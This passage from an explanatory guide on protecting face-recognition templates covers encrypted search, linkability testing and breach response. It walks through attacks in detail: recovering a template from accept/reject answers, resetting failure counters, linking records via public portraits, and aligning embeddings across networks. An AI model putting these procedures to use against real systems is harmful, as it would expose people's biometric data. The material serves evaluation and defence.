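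An earlier homomorphic system, HERS, took 48.9 seconds for the same search with full-length embeddings. IronMask, a form of fuzzy commitment, would need an estimated 98 seconds and about a terabyte of storage. A gym or even an airport could probably accept the fastest setting's loss of accuracy, so slow search is no longer a good reason to leave templates unencrypted.

The security depends on two machines. The local server holds the encrypted templates and the public key, while the key server holds only the secret key. When Ana looks at the camera, the local server computes an encrypted score for every member and sends the scores to the key server. The key server decrypts them, finds the highest and, if it is above the threshold, returns that member's position in the list.

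The local server still receives Ana's fresh embedding unencrypted. *IDFace* treats encrypting it as excessive when the goal is to protect stored templates. Some slower systems encrypt it, which matters more if the gym rents the server from a cloud company. As with smart cards, a dishonest operator could collect new embeddings as people arrive.

### Who can still link or reuse an encrypted template

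Encrypted templates are unlinkable because each encryption uses fresh random numbers. In the toy system, 2 becomes 158 with r = 2 but 58 with r = 7. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly tell whether two full-size encrypted templates contain the same embedding. The gym's and the pharmacy's records of Ana therefore look as unrelated as any other pair, even if both came from the same photograph.

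Cancelling a template works for the same reason. If a thief copies the encrypted table, the gym can create a new key pair, enrol everyone again and destroy the old secret key. The stolen table is then useless unless someone else kept a copy of the old key. With that copy, the thief can decrypt the table even years later, and Ana's face will probably still match it.

These protections fail against someone who has both the encrypted templates and the secret keys, since they can decrypt Ana's two records and compare them as before. A buyer should therefore ask who runs the key server. If one vendor runs it for both the gym and the pharmacy, that vendor can link their templates if it obtains both tables, though outsiders can't. Re-encryption doesn't help once *a* has leaked, because the new ciphertext encrypts *a* or something very like it.

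The argument in *IDFace* also covers only passive attackers, who read the stored data but do not interfere with the system. An intruder on the local server could do more, since that server is allowed to query the key server about any embedding.

### Recovering a template from accept and reject

An attacker who can ask such questions does not need to break the encryption. In the smart card prototype, roughly 130 yes-or-no answers would reveal a 64-bit template. *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?* (Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2026) extends the idea to full embeddings of 512 numbers. The attack works against any template protection that preserves the normal matching decisions.

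Suppose the system accepts any embedding within a distance T of Ana's. The accepted embeddings then fill a ball with radius T, and her template is at its centre. The attacker finds the centre by locating points on the surface:

1. Submit the embeddings of different people under Ana's account until one passes. On average this takes 1/FMR attempts.
2. From the accepted point, move a distance of 2T in a random direction. This is as far as the ball is wide, so the new point lies outside it.
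3. Try the point halfway between the accepted one and the rejected one, and keep halving the gap. After 20 steps, the attacker has located the surface to within about two millionths of T.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in other random directions until there is one more surface point than there are numbers in the embedding, and solve for the centre.

In two dimensions, three points are enough to find the centre. Suppose the attacker finds the points (4, 3), (5, 2) and (1, 4) on a circle with an unknown centre (u, v). All three are equally far from the centre, so subtracting one point's distance equation from another's removes the squares of u and v. The first two points give v − u = −2, and the first and third give 3u − v = 4. The centre is therefore (1, −1), five units from each point.

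The expected number of attempts is

1/FMR + P(d + 1),

where d is the length of the embedding and P is the number of halving steps. With an FMR of 0.001, d = 512 and P = 20, this is 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts. At ten attempts a second they would take 19 minutes, but at five a day they would take about six years. For a system that uses cosine similarity, the accepted embeddings form a cone around Ana's template and the attacker needs 20 fewer attempts.

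Rahimi and colleagues tested this on 300 people from each of two photo collections, using ArcFace and FaceNet at false match rates of 1% and 0.1%. They recovered 97.6% to 100% of the templates with an error below 1% of the system's threshold.

They also cut the number of attempts from over 10,000 to about 2,000 by searching only among embeddings that a real face could produce. A diffusion model generates a face, and the software adjusts the face until its embedding fits the surface points found so far. At five attempts a day, this shortens the attack from six years to about 13 months. This method requires a working copy of the recognition network, because the software has to calculate how each change to the face would affect the embedding.

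A stricter threshold lengthens only the first step. At an FMR of one in a million, finding an accepted face takes a million attempts on average. An attacker with a photograph of Ana can skip this search, but gains little from the rest of the attack because they already have an embedding close to hers. The attack is more useful against a nameless account like the one at the pharmacy. An attacker can use the recovered template to reconstruct a face or search other databases for the template's owner.

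### Limiting attempts, inputs and answers

The attack assumes that the attacker can submit lists of numbers directly, without showing a face to a camera. This is realistic if the gym's app computes the embedding on a customer's phone and sends it to the server, or if an intruder controls the door terminal. The attack is much harder if a trusted camera unit computes the embedding, signs it and sends it over a protected channel, and the server refuses anything unsigned. The attacker would then need printed or synthetic faces whose embeddings fall very close to a chosen point.

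NIST's cap of 50 consecutive failures would usually stop an attacker from finding a first accepted face, but it wouldn't stop the later steps of the attack. Once the attacker has an embedding that always passes, they can submit it after every 49 failures to reset the counter. The operator therefore needs to cap all attempts per account over a day or a month, including successful ones. A cap of five a day might annoy a gym member who goes in and out a lot, but hundreds of successful entries in one day should raise an alarm.

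In a system with separate servers, the key server has to do this counting, because an intruder may control the local one. The key server can't tell whose template a rejected search was probing, but it can count how often each member matches. About half of the halving steps should end in a match, so an attack on Ana's template would look like Ana arriving roughly 5,000 times.

The operator should also keep similarity scores inside the system. If a server reports cosine similarities, the query (1, 0, 0) returns 0.6, the first entry of Ana's template, and two more queries reveal the others. Recovering an embedding of 512 numbers takes at most 512 such queries. Rahimi and colleagues needed only about 50, because real embeddings vary mostly in a few dozen directions and they queried those first. An attacker making five attempts a day would finish in ten days. An interface that shows customers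 a "96% match" therefore reveals far more about the template than one that only opens the door.

Rahimi and colleagues also suggest adding some randomness to the threshold or the answers, and watching for sequences of attempts that close in on the boundary. Randomness alone only slows attackers, who can repeat a question and take the majority answer. It also causes more errors for genuine users whose scores are close to the threshold.

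## Measuring whether templates can be linked across applications

A buyer can test a claim of unlinkability much as they would test a claim of accuracy. The tester protects many people's templates with different keys, compares them, and checks whether pairs from the same person can be distinguished from pairs from different people. The most common procedure comes from Gomez-Barrero and colleagues' *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (journal version 2018). The draft revision of ISO/IEC 30136 includes the score it produces, D_sys.

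### Linkage functions and attackers

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues treat linkability as a matter of degree. Two templates are fully linkable if some method can establish with certainty that they come from the same person, and partly linkable if some method can show that this is more likely than not. The method is a linkage function, which takes two protected templates and returns a score.

The simplest linkage function is the system's own comparator, but an attacker who has studied the scheme can often find a better one. For example, the attacker can XOR the helper data in fuzzy commitment or shift PolyProtect templates before comparing them.

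The choice of function depends on what the attacker has. Gomez-Barrero lists these attacker models for evaluations under ISO/IEC 30136:

| Attacker model | What the attacker has | How they might link Ana's records |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Protected templates and a system they can run but not look inside | Run the comparator on the two templates |
| Collision | A large collection of biometric data and a system that makes similar protected templates | Also search for faces that produce templates like hers |
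| General, standard | Full knowledge of the scheme, statistics about the enrolled faces, and protected templates, but not the secret key | Exploit a weakness in the design |
| General, advanced | The same, plus the ability to have chosen data encrypted or decrypted | Learn from the answers how the key affects the templates |
| General, full disclosure | The same, plus the secret key | Undo the protection, or apply it to other photographs |

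A linkability figure means little unless the vendor says which of these attackers it applies to. *A Cryptanalysis of Two Cancelable Biometric Schemes based on Index-of-Max Hashing* uses a strict definition, in which the attacker gets both templates and both sets of secret parameters and is scored on how often they correctly judge whether the templates come from the same user. Many other tests only run the comparator on templates whose keys the attacker does not know.

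### The test procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Collect several photographs of each of many people.
2. Protect every photograph's embedding with K different keys, as though each person had joined K applications. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues recommend more than five and use ten.
3. Choose a linkage function and apply it to pairs of templates protected with different keys. Keep the scores of mated pairs (same person) apart from those of non-mated pairs (different people).
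4. Calculate the local measure D(s), which shows how linkable a pair with score s is, and then D_sys for the system as a whole.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with other linkage functions and report the highest D_sys, along with the data used and what the attacker knew.

The number of comparisons grows quickly. The face test in the 2018 study used four photographs of each of 210 people. Each person's four photographs make six pairs and the ten keys make 45, so there were 210 × 6 × 45 = 56,700 mated scores. The 210 people make 21,945 pairs of different people, which gave 21,945 × 45 = 987,525 non-mated scores.

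Each of these mated scores comes from two different photographs. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues consider it very unusual for two applications to enrol the same photograph, but it may be more common among operators that enrol people from passport photographs. Evaluators should test this case separately because some schemes are much weaker in it, as the attack on fuzzy extractors with two enrolments of one image showed.

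### Calculating D(s) and D_sys

The calculation needs two ratios. The likelihood ratio, LR, compares how common a score is in the two groups:

LR(s) = (share of mated pairs with score s) / (share of non-mated pairs with score s)

The prior ratio, w, is the probability that a pair is mated divided by the probability that it is not, before anyone looks at the score. Multiplying the two gives the odds that a pair with score s comes from one person. D(s) is the probability that the pair is mated minus the probability that it is not, with negative values set to zero:

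D(s) = 2 × LR(s) × w / (1 + LR(s) × w) − 1 if LR(s) × w is greater than 1, and otherwise 0

D_sys is the average of D(s) over the mated pairs:

D_sys = sum over all scores of (share of mated pairs with score s) × D(s)

Suppose a linkage function gives only low, middle and high scores, and w is 1.

| Score | Share of mated pairs | Share of non-mated pairs | LR | D(s) | Contribution to D_sys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
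| Low | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 0.714 | 0.43 |

A high score is six times as common among mated pairs as among non-mated pairs. With w = 1, a high-scoring pair therefore has a 6/7 (0.857) probability of being mated and a 0.143 probability of not being mated, a difference of 0.714. Since 60% of mated pairs get a high score, D_sys is 0.6 × 0.714 = 0.43.

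### How the size of the database changes the result

Setting w to 1 assumes that a pair is as likely to be mated as not. This is true if the attacker has Ana's gym template and knows that one of the pharmacy's two templates is hers. If the pharmacy has N customers including Ana, one pair is mated and N − 1 are not, so w = 1/(N − 1). Gomez-Barrero and colleagues use w = 1 as the worst case when the true ratio is unknown.

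With 1,001 customers, w is 0.001. Even a high score now gives LR × w = 0.006, well below 1, so D(s) is zero for every score and D_sys is also zero. The templates and the linkage function have not changed, but the system now appears fully unlinkable.

The attacker has still learned a lot. Keeping only the rows with high scores cuts the 1,000 strangers to about 100, with a 60% chance that Ana's row is still among those left. Other information can narrow the list further. Suppose both tables record sex and year of birth, and the customers are spread evenly over both sexes and 50 birth years. Matching on these details alone leaves Ana and about ten strangers, so each remaining row has about a 9% chance of being hers. A high score raises that to about 38%. D_sys would still be zero, because D(s) only counts scores at which the same person is more likely than not.

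A vendor could therefore get a reassuringly low D_sys for a leaky scheme by assuming a large database. A buyer should ask for the result at w = 1 and the two sets of scores used to calculate it. Fully linkable templates still score close to 1 whatever the size of the database. For example, if unprotected embeddings have an FMR of one in a million and an FNMR of 1%, a match has a likelihood ratio of 990,000, and D(s) at w = 0.001 is 0.998.

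### The worst linkage function counts

The 2018 study tested a face scheme based on Bloom filters, which record the bit patterns that occur in each block of features but not their positions. The features came from an older, hand-designed method and not from a neural network. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues tried four linkage functions:

| Linkage function | What the attacker needs | D_sys |
|---|---|---|
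| The system's own comparator | Templates | 0.07 |
| Difference in the number of 1s in the two templates | Templates | 0.08 |
| Rearranging one template to exploit an XOR step, then counting differing bits | Templates | 0.06 |
| Reconstructing the unprotected features and comparing those | Templates and the secret key | 0.25 |

The scheme's measured linkability is 0.25, more than three times the value from its own comparator. This is the highest result from four functions, and a fifth might give a higher one.

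Small changes to the function can also affect the result. Otroshi Shahreza's doctoral thesis, *On the Information in Deep Biometric Templates* (2024), compared templates protected by BioHashing using seven standard similarity measures. D_sys ranged from 0.0058 to 0.0102, although the attacker had the same information each time. Both values are low, but the higher is about 1.8 times the lower.

An average can also hide a serious risk to a few people. A D_sys of 0.06 could mean that everyone's templates are slightly linkable, or that 6% of people can be linked with near certainty and the rest not at all. The function in the table that scored 0.06 was partly the second case, because a few mated pairs had scores that no non-mated pair had, so D(s) was 1 for them. Gomez-Barrero and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to publish a plot of D(s) as well as D_sys. Such near-certain links are also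 the ones that remain reliable in a large database.

Two other schemes in the study, one for irises and one for signatures, scored 0 with their own comparators. The iris scheme XORs each code with a random string. Anyone who has the string can recover the original code by XORing it with the template, so the score of 0 applies only to attackers without the string. The signature scheme uses homomorphic encryption, and its score likewise applies only to attackers without the decryption key.

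#### Why ordinary error rates can mislead

Researchers used to judge unlinkability from accuracy figures. They measured how well the comparator told people apart when all templates had the same key, then repeated the test with different keys. If the error rate rose, they concluded the templates were unlinkable.

Gomez-Barrero and colleagues applied this test to a finger-vein scheme, which passed because its equal error rate rose from 1.91% to 4.48% with different keys. The scheme also passed another published test that compares error curves by eye. But an equal error rate of 4.48% means an attacker can correctly classify more than 95% of both mated and non-mated pairs, and D_sys was 0.92. The older test had shown that changing the key made linking harder, which is a much weaker property than unlinkability.

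### Badly chosen keys

The test result also depends on how the evaluator picks the keys. Gomez-Barrero cites a 2022 paper by Kirchgasser and Uhl in which D_sys was 0.02 with properly chosen keys and 0.45 with keys that cause collisions, where different keys produce templates that are too alike. PolyProtect has a mild version of this problem when two keys put exponent 1 in the same position.

An evaluation should therefore generate keys with the same software as the real system, and it may need more than ten keys. Suppose each application uses a single key for everyone, and one pair of keys in 100 collides. Ten keys make 45 pairs, so the chance that the test contains no colliding pair is about 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%. If every person has their own key in each application, the test covers far more pairs, but averaging hides the collisions. Even if every colliding pair were fully linkable, they would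 add only about 0.01 to D_sys.

The worst choice is to reuse a person's key across applications. When Otroshi Shahreza gave each person one BioHashing key for all their templates, D_sys was 0.957, almost the same as the 0.967 for unprotected embeddings. The gym and the pharmacy could make this mistake if they both derived Ana's key from her national identity number.

### Maximal leakage

D_sys is hard to interpret, partly because it depends so much on w. In one of the thesis's artificial examples, the same two sets of scores gave a D_sys of 0.006 with w = 0.1, 0.29 with w = 1 and 0.84 with w = 10. D_sys also leaves out evidence that two templates come from different people, which an attacker can use to rule people out.

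Otroshi Shahreza, Shkel and Marcel (2023), in *Measuring Linkability of Protected Biometric Templates Using Maximal Leakage*, proposed an alternative that does not use w. Maximal leakage is a quantity from information theory that measures how much an observation can improve someone's best guess about a secret. Here the secret is whether the pair is mated. For each score, the evaluator takes the larger of the mated and non-mated shares, adds these up and takes the base-2 logarithm:

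M = log₂ (sum over all scores of the larger share)

In the example with three bins, the larger shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.5, so M = log₂ 1.5 = 0.585. The sum means that, if half of all pairs are mated, an attacker who uses the scores as well as possible is right 1.5 times as often as one who guesses blindly (75% of the time instead of 50%). M also runs from 0 to 1, and it is never lower than D_sys when w is 1 or less.

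Small values of M are easier to judge when converted to an attacker's accuracy. For BioHashing templates made from a common face recognition network, Otroshi Shahreza reports an M of 0.0162. An attacker using that linkage function would be right at most 50.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

The guarantee covers only attackers who use the tested function. Measuring the leakage of the templates themselves would cover every function, but this is infeasible for templates of realistic size. A pair of 512-bit templates has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, and by the thesis's calculation an estimate accurate to 0.1 would take about 20 × 2¹⁰¹⁴ samples. Because M and D_sys depend on the functions tested, both are lower limits on the true linkability. A high value proves that templates can be linked, but an untested function might still link templates that score low.

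#### More than two templates

An attacker may have more than one template of the same person. Suppose a thief copies the gym's table, the gym replaces everyone's template, and the thief copies the new table too. The thief can find Ana's old and new templates by her name and compare both with each row of the pharmacy's table.

If the three-bin scores applied to each of two comparisons and were independent, the sum of the larger shares would rise from 1.5 to 1.65, and the attacker's best guess would be right 82.5% of the time instead of 75%. Keeping only the rows that scored high both times would cut 1,000 strangers to about ten, but the chance of keeping Ana would fall to 36%.

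Shahreza, Shkel and Marcel (2024), in *On Measuring Linkability of Multiple Protected Biometric Templates Using Maximal Leakage*, extended the measure to such cases by treating several scores as one combined observation. The thesis gives these results:

| What the attacker combines | M, first alone | M, second alone | M, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and voice templates, BioHashing | 0.0169 | 0.0162 | 0.0232 |
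| Templates from two face recognition networks, BioHashing | 0.0156 | 0.0149 | 0.0227 |
| Face templates under two keys, BioHashing | 0.0156 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |
| Face templates under two keys, homomorphic encryption | 0.0042 | 0.0031 | 0.0100 |

In the last row, the combined leakage is greater than the sum of the separate values. This may be a sampling effect, although it can also happen in theory when one score helps to interpret another. Without the secret key, properly encrypted templates should reveal practically nothing, so the true values should be close to zero. Chance differences between the two groups can only push M up, and combining scores makes these differences larger because it spreads the same data over more bins. D_sys has the same upward bias, so differences between very small values mean little.

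All the combined values are low. Even at an M of 0.0232, an attacker would be right only 50.8% of the time. For these schemes, with secret keys and ordinary comparisons, extra templates add little risk.

### How often developers run the test

Krivokuća Hahn and Marcel list 40 face protection methods in their 2021 survey and show how the developers of each supported its unlinkability or renewability:

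| Evidence | Methods |
|---|---|
| An experiment (in one case with a theoretical argument too) | 8 |
| A theoretical argument only | 3 |
| A statement without analysis | 19 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The usual claim was that the operator can change the key and the new template will be unrelated to the old one because the key is random. This is plausible for encryption but much less certain for transforms, where a new key always gives a different template, though not necessarily an unlinkable one. Five of the eight experiments used the 2018 procedure.

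More recent papers differ in whether they test for linkability. *Unlinkable Zero-Leakage Biometric Cryptosystem* (Hine, Kuzu and colleagues, 2023) combines theoretical and experimental evaluations. Otroshi Shahreza measured D_sys for six transforms of face templates and found values between 0.008 and 0.055, and the 2026 tests of PolyProtect measured D_sys for both random and selected keys. However, the developers of the 2025 smart-card prototype ran no such test. These few examples show that testing has become more common in some research groups, but not that it is now normal.

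Tests are lacking even though software for them is available. da/sec's *Measuring Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems*, a page from the Darmstadt research group behind D_sys, links to code that is free for teaching and academic use but not licensed for commercial use, so a vendor would need permission or its own version. A new version would need to handle scores that occur only among mated pairs, where calculating LR would require dividing by zero and D(s) should be 1. Otroshi Shahreza criticises the published code for setting LR to 1 in such cases, which by itself would give a D(s) of zero even though the link is certain.

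### Linking through a public photograph

The usual test compares one protected template with another. Someone who holds both databases and their keys doesn't need to do that. Suppose one company hosts the systems of both the gym and the pharmacy, and a dishonest employee finds Ana's portrait on her employer's website. The employee can then link her records in three steps:

1. Run the portrait through the gym's network, protect the resulting embedding with the gym's key, and look for a match in the gym's table.
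2. Do the same with the pharmacy's network, key and table.
3. Join the two matching rows.

The employee has used each system to recognise Ana without comparing a gym template with a pharmacy template, so it makes no difference if those two look completely unrelated. Any scheme that can recognise her from a new photograph is vulnerable to this, even one with a D_sys of zero in the usual test.

The method is also accurate. Suppose each table has 10,000 rows, the FMR is one in a million, and each system misses 5% of true matches with portraits like Ana's. The employee would find her in both tables about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95), with about a 1% chance of a false match in each table. Once the keys are known, protection may barely reduce this accuracy. In the thesis's test of BioHashing with known keys, the system missed 0.03% of true matches at an FMR of 0.1%, compared with 0.02% for unprotected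 embeddings.

Personal keys slow the search, but at the speed measured for PolyProtect, checking all 500 portraits on a company's website against 10,000 rows would still take under three hours per table.

An evaluator can include this attack by adding a linkage function that uses a collection of portraits. For each portrait, the function compares the protected portrait with both templates and keeps the lower of the two similarity scores. The linkage score is the highest of these lower scores. If the attacker has portraits of 80% of the people and finds 90% of those in both tables, D_sys is about 0.72. It stays about the same with w = 0.001, because two strangers' templates get a high score only through a false match.

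An attacker without a portrait may be able to reconstruct one from a protected template and its key. Otroshi Shahreza trained a neural network to do this and tested it on a public collection of face photographs. At an FMR of 0.1%, an unprotected system accepted 92.7% of the faces reconstructed from BioHashing templates and 77.5% of those from MLP-Hash. The same thesis reports a D_sys of about 0.01 for both schemes when the attacker only compares templates. The attacker has to train a new network for every key, so if each person has their own key, reconstructing a whole database would take a lot of computation, though targeting one person would not.

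A stronger transform can prevent reconstruction, but it can't stop someone from searching with a real photograph. Keeping the keys separate limits who can run that search, but operators also have to control who can use the search function. An employee who is allowed to upload a photograph to both systems and see the matching records can link Ana's records without seeing a template or a key.

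## Whether a different recognition network in each application prevents linking

Giving each application its own recognition network may not prevent linking, because for most of the face networks that researchers have tested, a simple conversion makes embeddings from different networks comparable. In the first example, anyone with both tables could link Ana's records because the gym and the pharmacy had bought the same network. If they had used different networks, her two embeddings would have looked unrelated without any keys or encryption, but someone could probably have converted one embedding and compared it with the other.

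### The 2025 proposal

Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, trained ten copies each of ResNet-18, the larger ResNet-100, and a vision transformer, which is a newer type of network. The ten copies of each network used the same photographs, loss function and settings, and presumably differed only in the random parts of training, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs.

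The copies were about equally accurate. The ResNet-100 copies averaged 97.49% on five standard tests, with a standard deviation of 0.04 percentage points. The transformers varied more, so Bhatta and colleagues recommend the ResNets.

They then ran one photograph of a person through one copy and a second photograph through another, and compared the two embeddings. In all 45 pairs of the ten copies, even the highest score for two photographs of one person fell below the threshold for an FMR of one in 10,000. A system using a new copy would therefore reject a thief who replayed a template from a cancelled one.

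After a breach, the operator would assign each affected person to another copy of the network and leave everyone else's template unchanged. Training a copy takes 10 to 18 hours on four graphics processors, and the operator can do this in advance. The operator also needs a photograph of each affected person, so it must either ask them for a new one or keep an archive. A leak of that archive would be worse than a leak of the templates. Bhatta and colleagues consider only verification. To search a whole database, the operator would have to run each visitor's photograph through every copy in use.

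They did not test unlinkability against an attacker who tries to convert embeddings, so the low scores show only that the system's own comparator fails. They argue that linking is very difficult without detailed knowledge of how the operator trained the network.

### How known pairs align two networks

Cosine similarity between embeddings from two networks is meaningful only if each position means the same thing in both, and training doesn't ensure this. A typical face network is trained by comparing each embedding with a list of weights for each person, and the result depends mostly on the angles between them. Rotating all the embeddings and weight lists together would leave every angle unchanged, so training doesn't favor any one orientation.

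A template with just two numbers per face is enough to show the effect. Suppose Ben is also a customer of both companies, and the pharmacy's network differs from the gym's by a rotation. Ana's two templates come from different photographs.

| Person | Gym's network | Pharmacy's network |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Ana | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

Comparing Ana's templates directly gives a score of 0.6 × (−0.6) + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.28, well below the gym's threshold of 0.7. Comparing her gym template with Ben's pharmacy template gives 0.96, a false match.

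Now suppose an attacker knows which two rows are Ben's. His embedding points at −53° in the gym's network and 37° in the pharmacy's, so the rotation is 90°, which turns any (x, y) into (−y, x). Ana's gym template becomes (−0.8, 0.6). This scores 0.96 with her own pharmacy template and −0.28 with Ben's. The attacker has linked Ana's records using only what they knew about Ben. (If one network might be a mirror image of the other, a second known person would settle it.)

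With 512 numbers, each known pair shows where one direction goes, so it takes about 512 pairs to pin down every direction. Fewer can be enough in practice, because real embeddings vary mostly in a few dozen directions. The pairs never fit perfectly, so the attacker looks for the rotation with the smallest total squared error. If the rows of X are the known embeddings from one network and the rows of Y are their partners from the other, the best rotation or mirror image is

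W = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

The second equation is the singular value decomposition, which any numerical software can compute. The attacker can also use ordinary least squares to fit a general linear map, which can stretch and skew the embeddings as well as rotate them.

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that if two classifiers of a common type always give the same predictions, their embeddings differ only by a linear map, provided the data are varied enough. Real networks never agree perfectly, so the theorem doesn't settle how well a linear map converts one network's face embeddings into another's.

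### Ten networks in 2021

In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2021) tested ten publicly available face networks that differed in architecture, loss function or training data, which ranged from 500,000 to 17 million images. They fitted 90 maps, from each network's embeddings to those of every other network, using 11,856 images run through both networks. They then compared the converted embeddings with the second network's own embeddings at a false match rate (FMR) of 1%.

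| Embeddings compared | Mean true accept rate |
|---|---|
| Both from the same network | 0.96 |
| From two networks, after a linear map | 0.95 |
| From two networks, after a rotation only | 0.91 |

Many of the rotations worked almost as well when fitted on only 256 pairs of embeddings. Fitting them required knowing only that both embeddings in each pair came from the same person, not who that person was.

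Some pairs of networks aligned poorly. One network, trained on a random 10% of the identities at each step, aligned poorly with three of the weaker networks, although a near-identical network trained on all the identities aligned well. Stricter thresholds also hurt the weaker networks more. The fitting and test images came from the same collection, so they probably showed many of the same people, which may have made the task easier.

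### Newer networks in 2026

The April 2026 study, *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, avoids this last problem by fitting each map on 70% of the people and testing it on the other 30%. It covers four face networks (ArcFace, AdaFace, MagFace and KPRPE) and ten general-purpose image models. The photographs come from CFP (500 people), LFW (5,749) and CASIA-WebFace (10,575).

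Without conversion, the system accepted about 1% of true matches at an FMR of 1%, which is no better than chance. The next table shows the share it accepted after a rotation.

| Networks | CFP | LFW | CASIA-WebFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace to AdaFace | 68.4% | 96.7% | 89.4% |
| AdaFace to KPRPE | 69.3% | 97.1% | 88.8% |
| KPRPE to MagFace | 58.0% | 96.6% | 89.0% |

After the rotation, searches ranked the right person first 77% to nearly 100% of the time. These figures probably overstate how well the attack works. Most people in LFW have only one photograph, so a success rate of 99% suggests that the database contained the same photograph used for the search. The gym and the pharmacy would usually have different photographs of Ana, so the table is a better guide.

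An attacker can fit the map without photographs of the operators' own customers. Rotations fitted on CFP, a collection of posed celebrity photographs, still matched 87% to 89% of same-person pairs in LFW, a collection of news photographs.

The general-purpose models were harder to align, and the hardest was SAM, a model trained to outline objects in images. But an operator would gain little by choosing such a model, because models that don't separate people well are also bad at recognising them.

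The study replies to Bhatta and colleagues and describes independently trained templates as "transferable rather than revocable". This claim goes slightly beyond its evidence, because the networks it tested differed in training data, loss function or architecture, and none were retrained copies of one another. A false match rate of 1% is also lenient, since searching 10,000 pharmacy rows for Ana would produce about 100 false matches.

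### What the attacker needs

The easiest way for an attacker to get matching pairs of embeddings is to run a few hundred public photographs through both networks, which gives one pair per photograph. A vendor that trained both networks can do this at any time. So can anyone who extracts the networks from a phone app or a door unit, or who can use a service that returns embeddings.

An attacker without access to the networks needs people they can already identify in both tables. Suppose a data broker buys the gym's and the pharmacy's tables, and 500 customers gave their names to both. The broker can match those 500 by name, fit a map between the two sets of templates, and use it to look for Ana among the pharmacy's nameless rows. Each pair would come from two different photographs, so the broker would probably need more pairs than the 2021 test did.

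Two participants in a US military research programme gave McNeely-White and colleagues embeddings from face recognition networks that the researchers could not access. The embeddings came with random identifiers instead of the source images, and those with the same identifier came from the same face. This was enough for the researchers to fit a map between the two networks' embeddings and match faces they had never seen.

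An attacker with access to only one of the networks can convert its embeddings to those of a public model. Rubab, Tong and Ross did this in *Unmasking Face Embeddings* (2026) with a linear map that takes a few seconds to fit. They could then search face templates with written descriptions and generate pictures that matched the original in 77% to 83% of seven attributes, such as sex, beard and glasses, compared with about 60% by chance. With CLIP, a public model that relates images to text, they picked the correct name from a list of 500 celebrities for 17% of ArcFace templates and 63% of those from a vision transformer. Naming people this way works much less well if they have few photographs online, so the attack would probably not identify Ana, but it could reveal a lot about her appearance.

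If the attacker has two tables of templates without names, no pairs known to come from the same person, and no access to either network, separate networks offer some protection, but it may not last. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) translates text embeddings between models without any paired examples, and *mini-vec2vec* (2025) presents a simpler method that uses only linear maps. Both papers deal with text, and whether the same approach works on face templates is an open question.

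### Incompatibility is not secrecy

A designer who relies on separate networks to prevent linking is in effect using each network as a secret key. A network is a poor key because it must be present wherever the system computes embeddings, the vendor usually has a copy, and an attacker can learn most of what they need from a few hundred matching pairs.

Training a different network for each application also takes dozens of processor-hours. If two copies differ mainly by a rotation, the operator could get much the same effect by generating a random rotation, which takes a computer a second, and applying it to ordinary embeddings. A random rotation would not reduce accuracy, and the operator could replace it without retraining anything. It would have the same weakness, however, since anyone with enough matching pairs could work it out.

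The same test therefore applies to any keyed transform. Comparing templates made with different keys shows only what happens when the attacker makes no attempt to learn how the keys are related. An evaluator should also do the following:

1. Protect the faces of several hundred people with both applications' keys, and tell the attacker which templates match.
2. Let the attacker fit a rotation, a linear map and a small neural network to these pairs.
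3. Use each fitted map as a linkage function on other people's templates, and report the highest D_sys.

The neural network matters because some schemes are not close to linear. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) trains a network to recover ordinary embeddings from face images that a privacy system has disguised, and can then use those embeddings to link people.

A transform with one key for all of an application's users is most at risk, since every known pair of templates helps an attacker convert everyone else's. If each person has their own key, one person's templates reveal little about how to convert another's. Properly randomised encryption should resist this attack because there is no fixed map to learn. McNeely-White and colleagues also recommend strong encryption for stored embeddings.

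### The experiment that would settle the dispute

None of these studies tried to align face networks that differ only in the randomness of training, the case Bhatta and colleagues proposed. The closest evidence comes from networks that classify pictures of objects and animals. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) trained three copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random seed. They correlated each number in one copy's embeddings with the number in the same position in another's. The average correlation was 0.003 before alignment and 0.813 after a rotation or reflection, measured on images not used to fit the alignment.

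In *Shared Representational Geometry Across Neural Networks*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained ten copies each of a small network and ResNet-18 on two image collections. Rotations explained about 90% of the variation in the small network's last layer, but less in ResNet-18. They suggest that larger networks have more freedom to learn different representations.

A researcher could test this directly with the ten ResNet-100 face networks. For each of the 45 pairs of networks, the researcher would fit a rotation and a linear map on 64, 256 and 1,024 known people, then compare different photographs of other people at the original threshold of one false match in 10,000. The researcher should repeat the fit with pairs from different photographs, as a data broker would have. Bhatta and colleagues have published their code, and retraining all ten networks would take at most 720 processor-hours.

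If most true matches returned after alignment, retraining the network would protect no better than a secret rotation. This result seems much more likely than true matches staying rare, because the copies learn from the same photographs with the same loss function, and even networks that share neither can often be aligned. If true matches did stay rare, retrained networks would offer real protection against this attack, and the next step would be to try more complex maps.

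## Revoking and replacing a compromised template

After a breach, an operator has to make the stolen data useless and then restore its customers' access. Whether it can make the data useless depends on what the thief took. Issuing a new template shuts out a thief who has only the old protected template, but not one who has a usable picture of the customer's face.

### What to do after a breach

Suppose a thief copies data from the gym's server. The gym first has to close the hole, or the thief can come back for the new templates too. It can then replace the old ones in six steps:

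1. Establish what leaked. The thief may have photographs, embeddings, protected templates, keys or several of these, and may have taken them from a backup or a vendor's copy. If the logs can't show that the keys were safe, the gym should assume the thief has them.
2. Block the old template everywhere, including on door units that keep their own copy of the database. Keep one copy offline for step 6.
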